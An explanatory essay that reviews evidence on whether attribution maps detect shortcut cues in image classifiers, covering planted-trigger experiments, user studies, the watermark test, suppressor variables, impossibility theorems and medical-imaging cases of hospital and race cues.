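Sun and colleagues chose their images well for comparing methods, because a changed diagnosis proves that the cue mattered for that image. An auditor who doesn't know the cue can't select images this way, and will see many in which the cue made no difference. Sun and colleagues' measure also favours small cues. If the dark area covered 20% of an image, the top 10% of pixels could include at most half of it, so even a perfect map would score 0.5.

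Attribution maps do not always locate small, visible cues well either. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted triggers that made a network give a chosen wrong answer. Some triggers were small patches, such as a smiley emoji that made the network answer "bullfrog" wherever it appeared in a picture. They tested 16 attribution methods on images containing these patches and compared the maps with the outline of the patch. Their baseline was an edge detector, which marks the outlines in a picture without using the network. Only occlusion, which covers one region at a time and records how the output changes, consistently beat the edge detector. Five other methods were slightly better than the baseline on average.

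Part of the failure may come from comparing the maps with the emoji's full outline. If a network recognises the emoji by its eyes, a map that marks only the eyes is right but will match the outline poorly. Denain and Steinhardt read the same results more favourably and say that most of the methods did find the trigger's approximate location, which might be all an auditor needs. But if an edge detector locates the trigger equally well, the map has not shown that the network uses the trigger.

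### What people notice

Adebayo and colleagues also ran a study with 200 people, which is closer to a real audit than any comparison of maps. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely), and gave their reasons. The researchers warned one group about possible spurious signals and told the other group nothing. Participants saw one of four things:

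- SmoothGrad maps
- the results of TCAV, a method that measures how strongly a class depends on a concept the user has named
- the training images with the most influence on a prediction
- the predictions alone

The median ratings were as follows.

| Participants saw | Not warned, sound model | Not warned, faulty model | Warned, sound model | Warned, faulty model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
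| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions alone | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

People who were not warned did not conclusively reject the faulty models with any of the methods. Among those who were warned, only the TCAV group conclusively rejected them. TCAV had an advantage because someone had already put the planted cue on its list of concepts.

The attribution maps were still of some use. Without a warning, people who saw maps gave the faulty models a median rating of 3 and the sound ones a 4, while people who saw only predictions gave both a 4. The researchers report that the lower rating was statistically significant. A 3 is the middle of the scale, so the maps seem to have made people hesitate without convincing them that anything was wrong. The warning did not change the map group's ratings, which is surprising if the main obstacle is not knowing what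 to look for.

Willingness to recommend a model may also be a poor measure of whether people have noticed its shortcut. In pilot studies for *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues, 2022), participants called a model fit for use even when they knew it was biased. The median ratings don't show how many people named the cue, which the evaluators counted in the wolf study. Of the participants, 51 were machine learning researchers or practitioners, and 52 had no familiarity with the field. A study of radiologists or experienced auditors might produce different results.

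*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021) tested whether attribution maps help people predict a network's answers. Grad-CAM, occlusion and SmoothGrad all helped significantly on a biased set of husky and wolf pictures, but none of the attribution methods helped on ordinary ImageNet pictures, where people had to understand why a network failed. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes the same experiments and explains the control condition, in which people saw a map of what stands out in the picture, computed without the network. They did worse than people who saw no map, so the benefit on the husky and wolf pictures didn't come just from having part of the picture highlighted.

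People can also find shortcuts without any explanation method. *Two4Two* (2021) introduced computer-generated pictures of two imaginary animals that differ in the position of their limbs. The researchers made other features, such as colour, predict the species as well. In a pilot, 30 participants saw a simple display of example pictures, and 43% noticed that the model used colour and 47% that it used rotation. Between 10% and 17% failed to reject a feature that the model did not use.

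Sixt and colleagues then used such pictures to compare explanation methods with 240 participants. Their baseline was a grid of 50 pictures sorted by the model's confidence in each species. Participants did better with the grid than with explanations that group image regions into concepts, and about as well as with counterfactuals, which alter a picture until the model's output changes. The study did not include attribution maps. The researchers gave the animals features that occupy the same pixels, such as colour and shape, because these are hard to tell apart on a map. Any test of attribution maps on natural images ought to include a grid like this one, since it takes very little effort to make and may reveal the same shortcuts.

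Naming a trigger is hard even with a list of possible answers. Casper and colleagues planted 12 triggers and surveyed 1,000 people about them. Participants saw pictures from nine feature-synthesis methods rather than attribution maps. These methods construct an image that provokes the network's wrong answer, so they don't need any example of the trigger. For each trigger, people chose from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. Participants averaged no more than 50% correct with any single method.

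The triggers were patches (such as the emoji), everyday objects (such as a fork) and styles (such as a texture of jellybeans or wood grain over the whole picture). No method was generally successful with styles. Blur and brightness also change the whole picture, so the weakness with distributed cues seems to extend beyond attribution. The researchers deliberately chose triggers that most people would recognise, and a real auditor would not have a list of eight options to choose from.

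### How planted cues differ from natural ones

Planted shortcuts may be easier to find than natural ones because experimenters make networks depend on them heavily. Casper and colleagues make this point about their own triggers. Seven of their eight patch and style triggers worked on more than 90% of images, and the networks in the bone-age experiment had to score above 0.85 to count as faulty. The horse classifier, by contrast, recognised many horses without a tag. In the experiment with random labels, the networks could learn only from the cue, so no proper feature drew attribution away from it. If a method misses a shortcut under these conditions, it will probably miss a weaker one of the same kind.

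In other ways, planted cues can be harder to detect. The patches of Casper and colleagues appeared in one of every 3,000 training images, so someone browsing the data would be unlikely to see one. A patch in a random position also forms no repeated pattern for an auditor to notice, unlike the tag along the bottom edge of the horse pictures. And a volunteer who has never seen a bone-age X-ray lacks the knowledge that might make a radiologist suspicious of a tag.

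Natural cues also tend to come in groups, like the signs that identify a hospital on its X-rays. *ICON decomposition* (2026) imitates this in an experiment that trains ten skin-lesion networks to rely to different degrees on a synthetic microscope artifact, which covers the partial reliance that the bone-age experiment left out. The experiment then adds a timestamp to a growing share of the images with the artifact, raising the correlation between the two from 0.32 to 0.95, to test whether an audit identifies the wrong one as the shortcut. These audits test concepts that the auditor has named, but the same design would suit attribution maps.

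Most comparisons of attribution methods date from 2021 to 2023 and used convolutional networks such as ResNet-50, so their scores describe the methods and models of that time. The experiments from 2025 and 2026 mostly test new methods or designs rather than repeat the earlier comparisons on current large vision models. Zhou and colleagues recommend a "dry run" that would help with any model. Before an audit, developers train a version that is certain to use a known cue and check that their chosen method reveals it.

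In the attribution experiments, researchers planted tags, squares, stripes, patches, printed numbers, dark areas, blur, noise and changes in colour or brightness. None of these was a semantic cue, such as a patient's sex or a neighbourhood's wealth, which an experimenter can't paste into a picture.

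## Do maps highlight a cue because the model uses it or because it stands out?

A copyright tag has sharp edges and differs in brightness from its surroundings. If attribution maps highlight such objects whatever the network has learned, a highlighted tag is no evidence that the network relies on it. Some famous discoveries could then be luck, with a conspicuous object that happened to be a shortcut. One way to test this is to give the same picture to networks that rely on a cue and networks that don't, then compare the maps.

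### The watermark experiment

Clark and colleagues made this comparison with their watermarked pictures of cats and dogs. The watermark was a light, translucent logo. They trained one group of networks with the logo mostly on dogs, a second, balanced group with it on half of each class, and a third group on pictures without it.

Each group had 25 small convolutional networks. In the first group, the networks' area under the ROC curve dropped when the logo was no longer associated with dogs, which shows that they relied on it.

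The researchers then made two copies of every test picture, one with the logo and one without, and drew maps with five methods. These were integrated gradients, a gradient-based version of SHAP, two variants of LRP (LRP-ε and LRP-αβ), and deconvolution, a forerunner of Guided Backprop. They also applied an edge filter, which compares each pixel with its four neighbours. For each map they calculated

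relative importance = (average importance of a logo pixel) / (average importance of a pixel in the whole picture)

so a score of 1 means that the logo's area gets no more than its share. The table gives the average scores for cat pictures with the logo. Dog pictures scored slightly lower.

| Method | Logo tied to dogs in training | Logo on half of each class | No logo in training |
|---|---|---|---|
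| Deconvolution | 1.38 | 1.36 | 1.82 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.89 | 1.72 | 2.44 |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.87 | 1.70 | 2.38 |
| LRP-ε | 1.97 | 1.76 | 2.32 |
| LRP-αβ | 2.11 | 1.77 | 3.18 |
| Edge filter (no network) | 1.79 | 1.79 | 1.79 |

Without the logo, the same area of the same pictures scored between 0.99 and 1.24. Most methods and the edge filter therefore gave the logo about twice the average importance whether or not the network relied on it. Results were similar when the logo's position varied between pictures.

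Across all the networks, the presence of the logo explained between 45% and 67% of the variation in the scores, depending on the method. The training data explained only 2% or 3% in a comparison of the first two groups of networks. These percentages somewhat exaggerate the contrast, because explained variation grows with the square of a difference. For integrated gradients on cat pictures, adding the logo raised the score by about 0.74, and tying the logo to dogs in training raised it by about 0.13. The second effect is roughly a sixth of the first, but squaring both makes it roughly a thirty-sixth.

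The smaller effect is real, since every method gave the logo more importance in the networks that relied on it than in the balanced ones, but an auditor could hardly use it on a single picture. The published standard errors imply that the integrated-gradients scores have a standard deviation of about 0.24 across cat pictures. If the scores follow a bell curve, an auditor who flags every score above 1.8, about halfway between the two averages, would flag about 64% of the pictures when the network relies on the logo and about 36% when it doesn't. Averaging over hundreds of pictures would separate the two groups, but the auditor would still need to know what score to expect from a network without the shortcut.

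The highest scores came from the networks that had never seen the logo. Their maps may have been partly right, even though this result looks like the method's worst failure. An unfamiliar logo can disturb a network, and these networks had an area under the ROC curve of 0.90 on pictures without the logo, 0.87 when half the pictures in each class had it, and 0.85 when most of the dog pictures did. The drop from 0.87 to 0.85 suggests that the logo pushed answers towards "cat", although scores varied a good deal between networks. A map that highlights such a logo is correct about the model, even though the model has learned no shortcut.

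The balanced networks give a cleaner test. If the logo had consistently pushed their predictions towards one class, their score would have changed when the logo became more common on dogs, but it stayed at 0.89. The logo could still have changed individual predictions in both directions, since Clark and colleagues report scores for whole test sets and not how each prediction changed when they added the logo.

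They conclude that low-level properties of the picture dominate the maps, largely independently of the model. The dominance of low-level properties is well supported for the networks they tested, but the claim of independence is too strong, because the maps changed considerably between the balanced networks and those that had never seen the logo. For deconvolution, that difference in training explained 33% of the variation. Whether a network had seen the logo affected the maps more than whether it had learned the shortcut.

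### Bright pixels and sharp edges

Different methods respond to different kinds of conspicuousness. Clark and colleagues repeated the experiment with inverted colour values, so that 1 stood for the darkest shade and 0 for the brightest. The pictures looked the same to a person, and newly trained networks performed almost exactly as before. But Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε now gave the logo's area less importance with the logo than without it. Integrated gradients did the same, except in the networks that had never seen the logo, whose scores did not visibly shift. Deconvolution and LRP-αβ still gave the logo extra importance.

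Multiplication explains much of this. In a linear model, integrated gradients with a baseline of zero multiplies each pixel's weight by its value. If a logo pixel has the value 0.9 and the weight 2, its score is 1.8. After the inversion, the value is 0.1 and the weight is −2, so the score is −0.2, although the model's output for the picture is unchanged. With the usual encoding, such a method tends to give larger scores to a white tag than to a black one, even when both are equally obvious to a person. A different baseline would change this, but an auditor who doesn't know the cue can't know which baseline would reveal it.

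The researchers also tested a distributed cue, the overall lightness of a picture. They used 30,000 photographs of animals and vehicles. In the first version, they tied lightness to the class by darkening half of the animals and brightening half of the vehicles. In a balanced version, they darkened a quarter of each class and brightened another quarter. In a third, they gave all pictures a similar range of lightness. Networks trained on the first version relied heavily on the cue. They scored 0.97 on similar test pictures and 0.64 on the balanced ones, a much larger drop than the logo caused.

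A cue that covers the whole picture has no location, so the researchers stored each pixel as hue, lightness and saturation and measured how much importance each method gave to lightness. For a network that has learned to use the cue, a dark picture is as informative as a bright one, so lightness should matter more in both than in an ordinary picture. Four of the five methods gave lightness more importance in bright pictures and less in dark ones, whatever the training data. Only deconvolution gave the results an auditor would want, with lightness slightly more important in both dark and bright pictures when the network relied on the cue, and no noticeable difference in the other networks.

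That is a small success for attribution on a distributed cue, but it would be hard to repeat in a real audit. Image classifiers usually take red, green and blue values as input, with no separate channel for lightness. An auditor would build a network with a lightness channel to measure its importance only if they already suspected that lightness was the cue.

The resemblance between attribution maps and edge filters was known before the watermark experiment. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) explains it using a network with a single convolutional layer. In that network, a pixel's gradient depends only on which nearby units are active. In a patch of even sky, the same units are active everywhere, so every pixel has the same gradient. At an edge, the pattern of active units changes, and so does the gradient. An outline can therefore appear on the map even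 if the network's weights are random.

The researchers tested larger networks by replacing the learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back. A map that depends on what the network has learned should change completely. Gradient and Grad-CAM maps did change, while Guided Backprop maps hardly did, which is consistent with that method's false alarms on planted tags. With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible and the sizes of the scores stayed similar, but the correlation between the original and new signed scores fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were random.

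In the watermark experiment, Clark and colleagues took the absolute value of every score. For methods like integrated gradients, this removed the signs, which are the part of the map that depends most on the learned weights. With the signs, they could have checked whether the logo counted as evidence for "dog" in the networks that relied on it and for neither class in the balanced ones. Their result applies to maps of overall importance, and signed maps might separate the two groups of networks better.

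### When the map follows the model

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), a reply to the 2018 tests, used pictures that each contained a digit and a shape. One network learned to name the digit and another learned to name the shape. The maps highlighted whichever object determined the network's label, and they looked different from the maps of a random network. Even Guided Backprop passed this version of the test. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) concludes more generally that a failed randomization test reflects a particular combination of method, network and task, so it does not show that the method fails everywhere.

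The networks in the two-object and watermark experiments differed in how much they relied on the cue, which may explain why the results seem to conflict. In the two-object experiment, the shape doesn't help a network name digits. The networks that had learned the logo shortcut still scored 0.86 on pictures without logos, so they must have relied largely on the animals. Maps may distinguish a network that uses an object from one that ignores it, but not show how much a network uses it.

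Mohammad and Younis (2026), in *HullProbe*, provide evidence of this from larger networks. They tinted ships' hulls red or blue so that the colour matched the label in 90% of the training pictures, although the proper cue was the superstructure above the hull. They trained ResNet-50 networks in the ordinary way and with four methods meant to reduce reliance on shortcuts. For each network, they measured how often recolouring the hull changed a correct prediction and what share of attribution fell on the hull, which covered about 12% of the picture.

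| Training method | Predictions changed by recolouring | Grad-CAM on hull | Integrated gradients on hull | RISE on hull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 38.9% | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| Extra weight on pictures the network got wrong | 34.3% | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| Balanced groups in the training data | 33.5% | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| Training aimed at the worst-performing group | 19.6% | 0.33 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
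| Final layer retrained on balanced data | 12.0% | 0.31 | 0.20 | 0.12 |

RISE, which hides random parts of the picture and records the change in the output, gave the hull no more importance than its share of the picture's area. Grad-CAM and integrated gradients highlighted the hull, but their scores stayed almost the same while the share of changed predictions fell by more than two-thirds. A developer who used the maps to check whether retraining had removed the shortcut would see almost no improvement.

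The comparison is a somewhat unfair test of the maps. A hull is a real part of a ship, so a network that had stopped using the colour could still legitimately use the hull's shape, and a map would highlight the same pixels in either case.

There is fairly good evidence that the horse tag was not highlighted merely because it stands out. The deep network's map did not centre on it, and cut-and-paste tests confirmed that the other model, a Fisher vector classifier, relied on it. The watermark experiment by Clark and colleagues also did not recreate the original conditions. They used networks with three convolutional layers, images of 128 by 128 pixels, and the default settings of each attribution method. They compare their design with earlier work on similar networks, but a Fisher vector classifier is a different kind of model. Their defence of default settings is reasonable, because an auditor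 who doesn't know the right answer can't tune a method to find it.

The experiment makes a single bright patch weaker evidence of a shortcut. It also suggests another way the published cases could overstate what attribution can do. Suppose maps highlight most conspicuous objects, and auditors test each one. Some objects will turn out to be shortcuts and be published as case reports. The rest will fail their confirmation tests, and few people will hear about them. Every published case would then be true, even if the maps were not much better than an edge filter at identifying which objects to test.

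### Features that help without predicting the label

Maps can also highlight suppressors, which help a model cancel noise but say nothing about the label. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, illustrate this with two features, building on earlier work by Haufe and others. The first feature is the label plus noise, and the second is the noise alone:

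x₁ = label + noise, x₂ = noise

A model that computes x₁ − x₂ recovers the label exactly. In the table below, the label is +1 or −1 and the noise is +2 or −2. The last two columns show the LRP scores, weight × value.

| Label | Noise | x₁ | x₂ | Output x₁ − x₂ | Score for x₁ | Score for x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +2 | 3 | 2 | +1 | 3 | −2 |
| −1 | +2 | 1 | 2 | −1 | 1 | −2 |
| +1 | −2 | −1 | −2 | +1 | −1 | 2 |
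| −1 | −2 | −3 | −2 | −1 | −3 | 2 |

x₂ alone doesn't help predict the label, since each value of x₂ occurs equally often with both labels. But if the signs are ignored, x₂ receives 8 of the 16 points of attribution in the table. In a photograph, x₁ could be a patch of fur under a translucent logo and x₂ a patch of the same logo over plain background. A network could use the background patch to calculate how much the logo brightened the fur.

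Wilming and colleagues derived the scores for a more general case where the noise in the two features is only partly correlated. Gradients, LIME, SHAP, integrated gradients and counterfactual explanations all gave the suppressor a non-zero score whenever the noise was correlated at all. Ranking the features does not solve the problem, because the suppressor's weight can be more than twice that of the informative feature. An earlier benchmark, *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021), found that many popular methods performed poorly on simulated data of this kind.

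Whether this counts as an error depends on what an attribution score is supposed to mean. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) holds that a method should give importance only to features statistically associated with the label. By that standard, the scores for x₂ are wrong. But the map describes the model correctly, because the model does use x₂. Setting x₂ to zero changes the outputs to 3, 1, −1 and −3, two of which have the wrong sign.

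Suppressors are therefore a problem for confirmation tests as well as for maps. Removing x₂ changes the predictions, and adding 2 to x₂ always pushes the output towards −1, just as pasting in a tag pushed a classifier towards "horse". An auditor could easily mistake x₂ for a shortcut and try to fix a model that was working properly. To avoid this, the auditor can count how often the feature occurs with each label in the training data. For the horse tag, this count supports calling it a shortcut, because the tag was linked to horses.

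Some methods give x₂ a score of zero by using the data as well as the model. One of them, Pattern, scores each feature by its covariance with the model's output, which is 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂ in the table. But a third feature that always equalled the label would also have a covariance of 1, even if the model gave it no weight, so Pattern can't show on its own whether a model relies on a cue.

Requiring an association with the label can also exclude features that matter. If the label depends on whether two switches are in the same position, neither switch predicts the label alone, but together they determine it. *cc-Shapley* (2026) makes this general point about measures that assess one feature at a time, and notes that published definitions of a suppressor partly contradict each other.

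Suppressors probably do not explain the watermark result. If the networks had mainly used the logo to clean up the image, it should have had more importance in the balanced networks than in those trained without it, but it had less.

### What the impossibility theorems prove

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) ask whether a feature's score can reveal how a model responds when that feature changes slightly. Their main theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on the baseline. It is linear if each feature gets the score it would get alone whenever the model's output is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature. SHAP and integrated gradients meet both conditions.

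Completeness alone shows the difficulty when a model has only one feature. If the baseline is 0 and the feature's value is 1, the feature's score is f(1) − f(0). The table compares four possible models.

| Model | f(0) | f(1) | Score | Effect of a small change near 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rises to 1 by the halfway point, then stays flat | 0 | 1 | 1 | None |
| Stays at 0 until the halfway point, then rises | 0 | 1 | 1 | Large |
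| Stays at 0 throughout | 0 | 0 | 0 | None |
| Rises to 1 by the halfway point, then falls | 0 | 0 | 0 | Large |

A score of 1 is compatible with both kinds of behaviour, and so is a score of 0. The theorem generalizes this. Choose any two ways in which a model might respond near the input, and any test that tries to tell them apart from the attribution scores. Then

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

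where both quantities refer to the worst case among all the models under consideration. Random guessing already achieves a sum of 1. A rule that ignores the model and flags 30% of cases at random, for example, has a sensitivity of 30% and a specificity of 70%.

The proof needs two assumptions. The baseline must include values outside the small range being tested, as a black image does for any pixel that isn't nearly black. The set of possible models must also include piecewise linear functions like those in the table, which ordinary neural networks can represent. The proof keeps the model's behaviour near the input fixed and changes the function elsewhere to give the score any desired value.

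The theorem rules out a guarantee, but attribution methods may still work in practice because trained networks may rarely resemble the worst case. The theorem also concerns small changes, whereas someone checking whether a model relies on a tag usually wants to know what happens when the tag is removed. In the one-feature example, the score gives the exact effect of removal if removing the feature means setting it to the baseline. The theorem also doesn't cover every method. Plain gradients are reliable for small enough changes, and LRP's conservation rule involves no baseline, so the theorem as stated does not apply to the horse map.

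To test whether the problem arises in practice, Bilodeau and colleagues trained networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. They changed one feature at a time and checked whether the attribution scores predicted which features affected the output most. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method clearly beat guessing on images. The image tests changed single pixels, but a tag covers many pixels that change together, so the results are weaker evidence about tags than about the fine detail of a map.

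*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof of a different limit. When features are strongly correlated, equally good models can disagree about which one matters more. No ranking can then be true to each model, stay the same across models, and order every pair of features. If a hospital's X-rays always carry both a token and a particular typeface, retraining the network could shift its reliance from one to the other. An auditor with a single finished network can avoid this limit by not requiring the ranking to stay the same across models, but the audit may not apply to the next version.

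For small changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend querying the model directly. The auditor changes the suspected feature at random many times and watches the output. If the output can't change faster than a known rate L, the chance of detecting an effect of size ε within a range δ after n queries is at least

1 − (1 − 2ε / Lδ)ⁿ

With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, each query has a 40% chance of revealing the effect, and five queries together have a 92% chance. This procedure never flags a feature that has no effect. But the number of queries needed rises exponentially with the number of features that have to change together. For a watermark of only ten pixels, the researchers estimate that a sensitivity above 90% requires about 20,000 queries, and the auditor must already know which ten pixels to change.

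## Shortcuts that were found without attribution

Researchers have also found shortcuts, and cues that could become shortcuts, without relying on attribution maps. They have predicted a patient's race or hospital from an image, balanced test sets so that a suspected cue no longer helped, tested models on images from other sources, and covered the part of an image that a doctor would examine. Many of the cues they found were spread across the whole image, and some weren't visible. These cases are a partial sample of what attribution misses, and they are most informative where researchers also made attribution maps.

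### A cue that nobody could locate

Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from chest X-rays, which radiologists generally assume is almost impossible. Networks trained on one of three X-ray collections had an area under the ROC curve of 0.91 to 0.98 on the other two, where 0.5 is chance.

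They then looked for the cue. Body-mass index alone gave a score of 0.55, diagnoses at most 0.61, and age, sex, disease and body build combined 0.65. After they clipped the brightest pixels, which mostly show bone, the score for Black patients was still about 0.95.

Filtering the images did not isolate the cue either. A low-pass filter keeps broad shapes and removes fine texture, and a high-pass filter does the opposite. Networks trained on heavily filtered images of either kind still did well. The radiologists on the team could not recognize some of the high-pass images as X-rays.

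Masking gave a similar result. Both the lungs and the rest of the image carried information about race, though neither carried as much as the whole image. The researchers also divided X-rays into a grid of nine cells. Removing any one cell barely changed the score, and the model usually scored almost as well with only a single cell.

Saliency maps did not help. No region consistently stood out, and when the researchers covered the regions the maps marked, the score fell but stayed at 0.67 or above. The fall suggests that those regions carried some of the information. To know whether they carried more than other regions, one would have to cover random regions of the same size and compare the scores.

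The maps may still have been accurate. If almost any ninth of an X-ray is enough to identify race, a map has no particular place to mark. But this was an easy case for an auditor, who knew that the network's only task was to recognise race. A network that diagnoses pneumonia would be harder to audit, because any use of race would be mixed with its use of signs of disease.

Two results fit less well with the idea of a strong cue present everywhere. A network trained on data with equal disease rates scored only 0.75, a drop that the main article doesn't explain. For heart ultrasound videos, *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports that race predictions were weaker, transferred poorly between institutions, and seemed to depend on other differences between the groups.

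Gichoya and colleagues trained networks to detect race in medical images, which proves that the images contain this information. They did not show that any diagnostic network uses it. Citing earlier reports that diagnostic models perform unequally across racial groups, they suggest that the models use race. That is possible, but unequal performance can have other causes, such as less accurate labels for some groups.

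### Diet from a knee X-ray

Another way to expose shortcuts is to ask a network to predict something that the image should not reveal. Brandon Hill, Frances Koback and Peter Schilling trained networks to predict from knee X-rays whether patients avoided beer or refried beans. Health Imaging's *How AI 'cheating' could impact algorithm reliability* gives areas under the curve of 0.73 for beer and 0.63 for beans.

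These scores are modest, but a knee X-ray shows no direct sign of what the patient eats. Dartmouth Health, the researchers' own institution, reports in *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer* that such models often rely on differences in X-ray equipment or on markers of the clinical site. In a related paper, *Algorithmic shortcutting in medical image analysis*, Koback, Hill and colleagues (2024) predicted the clinical centre from knee X-rays with over 95% accuracy. If eating habits differ between the regions the centres serve, a model could beat chance just by recognising the centre. Some of the score could also come from anatomy, since age, sex and weight affect both knees and diets.

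The researchers tried to remove the cues, with little success. When they prevented a network from using one, it learned another it had previously ignored. Any audit that stops at the first shortcut it finds, including one that starts from an attribution map, would miss such a replacement.

The researchers drew saliency maps for the bean task. InDepthNH's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer* says in a caption that the maps' focus varied across the images, and *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism* calls the maps spurious. When the focus shifts between images, an auditor can't tell from the maps which feature the model is using. Here the task was absurd enough to signal a problem without them, but if the networks had been predicting arthritis, a bright patch on the joint would have looked medically plausible.

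### Reading the hospital from a model's internal features

Attribute prediction can also examine a model already trained for another purpose. The auditor runs images through the model and records each image's embedding, which is the set of numbers a late layer produces for it. The auditor then trains a simple classifier to predict a suspected attribute, such as the hospital an image came from, from the embeddings alone. If the classifier succeeds on new images, the model has kept information about that attribute.

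de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, applied this to ten pathology foundation models, which are large networks trained on tissue images for other developers to adapt. Their 2,000 test images covered five cancer types and five medical centres. From the embeddings of one model, Phikon-v2, a classifier recognised the centre with 99.3% accuracy and the cancer type with 83%. Even the model with the weakest embeddings revealed the centre more often (69%) than the cancer type (49%).

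The researchers also measured which of the two does more to organise the embeddings. For every image, they took the 50 others with the most similar embeddings and calculated

R = (neighbours with the same cancer type) / (neighbours from the same centre)

added up over all images. If an average image had 30 neighbours with its cancer type and 40 from its centre, R would be 0.75. Only one model, Virchow2, scored above 1, at 1.2. But R needs to be read together with accuracy. In this dataset, two random images share a cancer type exactly as often as they share a centre, about 21% of the time, so a useless model with random embeddings would also score about 1.

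A model's features can reveal which hospital a slide came from even if the model never learned to rely on the hospital as a shortcut. *Biased data, biased AI* (2023) compared two networks of the same design on slides from more than 140 institutions. One had been trained to classify cancers on slides from the same archive, and its features revealed the institution with over 86% accuracy. The other had been trained only on everyday objects, and its features revealed the institution with 70% accuracy. The second network had never been trained on cancer, so it can't have learned hospitals as a shortcut to classifying it. Its features respond to colour and texture, which differ between laboratories.

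de Jong and colleagues came closer to showing use by examining errors. They predicted each image's cancer type from its nearest neighbours and looked at the neighbours responsible for wrong answers. For the two cancers with images from all five centres, a model that ignored the centre would draw a fifth of these neighbours from the image's own centre. For Phikon-v2, the share among the closest ones was over 95%. The centre was clearly misleading this classifier. A classifier with adjustable weights might learn to ignore the features that encode the centre, so the result may not carry over to every tool built on the model.

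Later work supports the general finding. *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive* (2025) reports that outputs still vary when different scanners record the same tissue. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) describes an evaluation in which Kömen and others tested 20 models. Robustness scores ranged from 0.463 to 0.877, and no model was fully robust. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) compares 20 models on three benchmarks and finds that their ranking is much the same on each, so the differences between models are not specific to one dataset. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) reports that further training reduced the problem, making every model tested more robust across centres.

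Methods that search embeddings can raise false alarms, as attribution maps can. *SHORTKIT-ML* (Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 of these methods. On artificial data with no shortcut, three of them flagged one every time. On a collection of chest X-rays, six to eight of the 13 flagged the embeddings as encoding the patient's sex. Without the three unreliable methods, the count was three to five out of ten.

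### Balancing the data to see whether the model needs the cue

An auditor can check whether a model depends on a cue by building a test set in which the cue is useless. Suppose 80 of 100 X-rays with a fracture come from scanner A, compared with 40 of 100 without one. A model that recognises only the scanner would have an area under the curve of (1 + 0.8 − 0.4) / 2 = 0.7. If the auditor replaces the X-rays without a fracture with 100 others, 80 of them from scanner A, the same model would score 0.5, while a model that recognises fractures would still do well.

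Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019), in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, studied a network trained on 17,587 hip X-rays from a New York health system. They showed that its image features could predict all 19 of the patient and hospital variables they tried. The area under the curve was 1.00 for the scanner model, 0.79 for whether the doctor had marked the order as a priority, and 0.78 for fracture itself.

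The researchers then paired each of the 207 test X-rays that showed a fracture with one that did not, matching the two more closely each time.

| How the researchers chose the X-rays without a fracture | Area under the curve |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.77 |
| Similar age and sex | 0.76 |
| Also similar weight for height, pain and recent falls | 0.67 |
| Also similar scanner, department and other hospital variables | 0.52 |

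In the last test the network did no better than chance (95% confidence interval 0.46 to 0.58). This is strong evidence that it had been predicting fractures from the circumstances of the X-ray. The test does not show which variables the network relied on, because the researchers matched many of them at once. Balancing only age and sex, a common precaution, would not have revealed the problem.

The network was also weak. Its training data included only 572 X-rays with a fracture, and the researchers shrank the images to 299 by 299 pixels, which may have erased small cracks. They ran the same kind of test on a hip fracture model by Gale and others, which scored 0.99 on both random and matched X-rays. That model was trained on more fractures and used higher-resolution images of only the area around the hip joint. The researchers had fewer variables for matching, so the result doesn't completely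 rule out a shortcut.

The main article includes no attribution maps, so nobody can tell from it whether maps would have revealed the New York network's problem.

### Keeping hospitals apart

An auditor who knows which hospital supplied each image, but not what distinguishes the hospitals, can keep any hospital from appearing in both the training and the test data. Howard, Dolezal and colleagues (2021), in *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy*, worked out how to do this for The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a large public archive of tumour slides from many institutions.

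The researchers first showed that networks could recognise which hospital a slide came from. The average area under the curve was between 0.964 and 0.998, depending on the type of cancer. Slides differ in how long the tissue sat in the dye, the scanner settings, and how the laboratory preserved the sample. Developers often standardise the colours to remove these differences, but the score stayed above 0.85 with every technique the researchers tried, including two that turned the slides grey.

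Next they trained networks to predict 58 features of patients and tumours, using two versions of three-fold cross-validation. In both, they divided the slides into three groups, trained on two and tested on the third, and rotated until they had tested on every group. In the ordinary version, slides from one hospital could fall into all three groups. In the other, which they call preserved-site cross-validation, all of a hospital's slides stayed in one group. They used an optimisation program to assign hospitals to groups so that the feature was about equally common in each.

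| Feature | Hospitals mixed | Hospitals kept apart |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic ancestry, breast cancer | 0.798 | 0.507 |
| Genetic ancestry, colorectal cancer | 0.883 | 0.795 |
| RHOA mutation, head and neck cancer | 0.733 | 0.470 |
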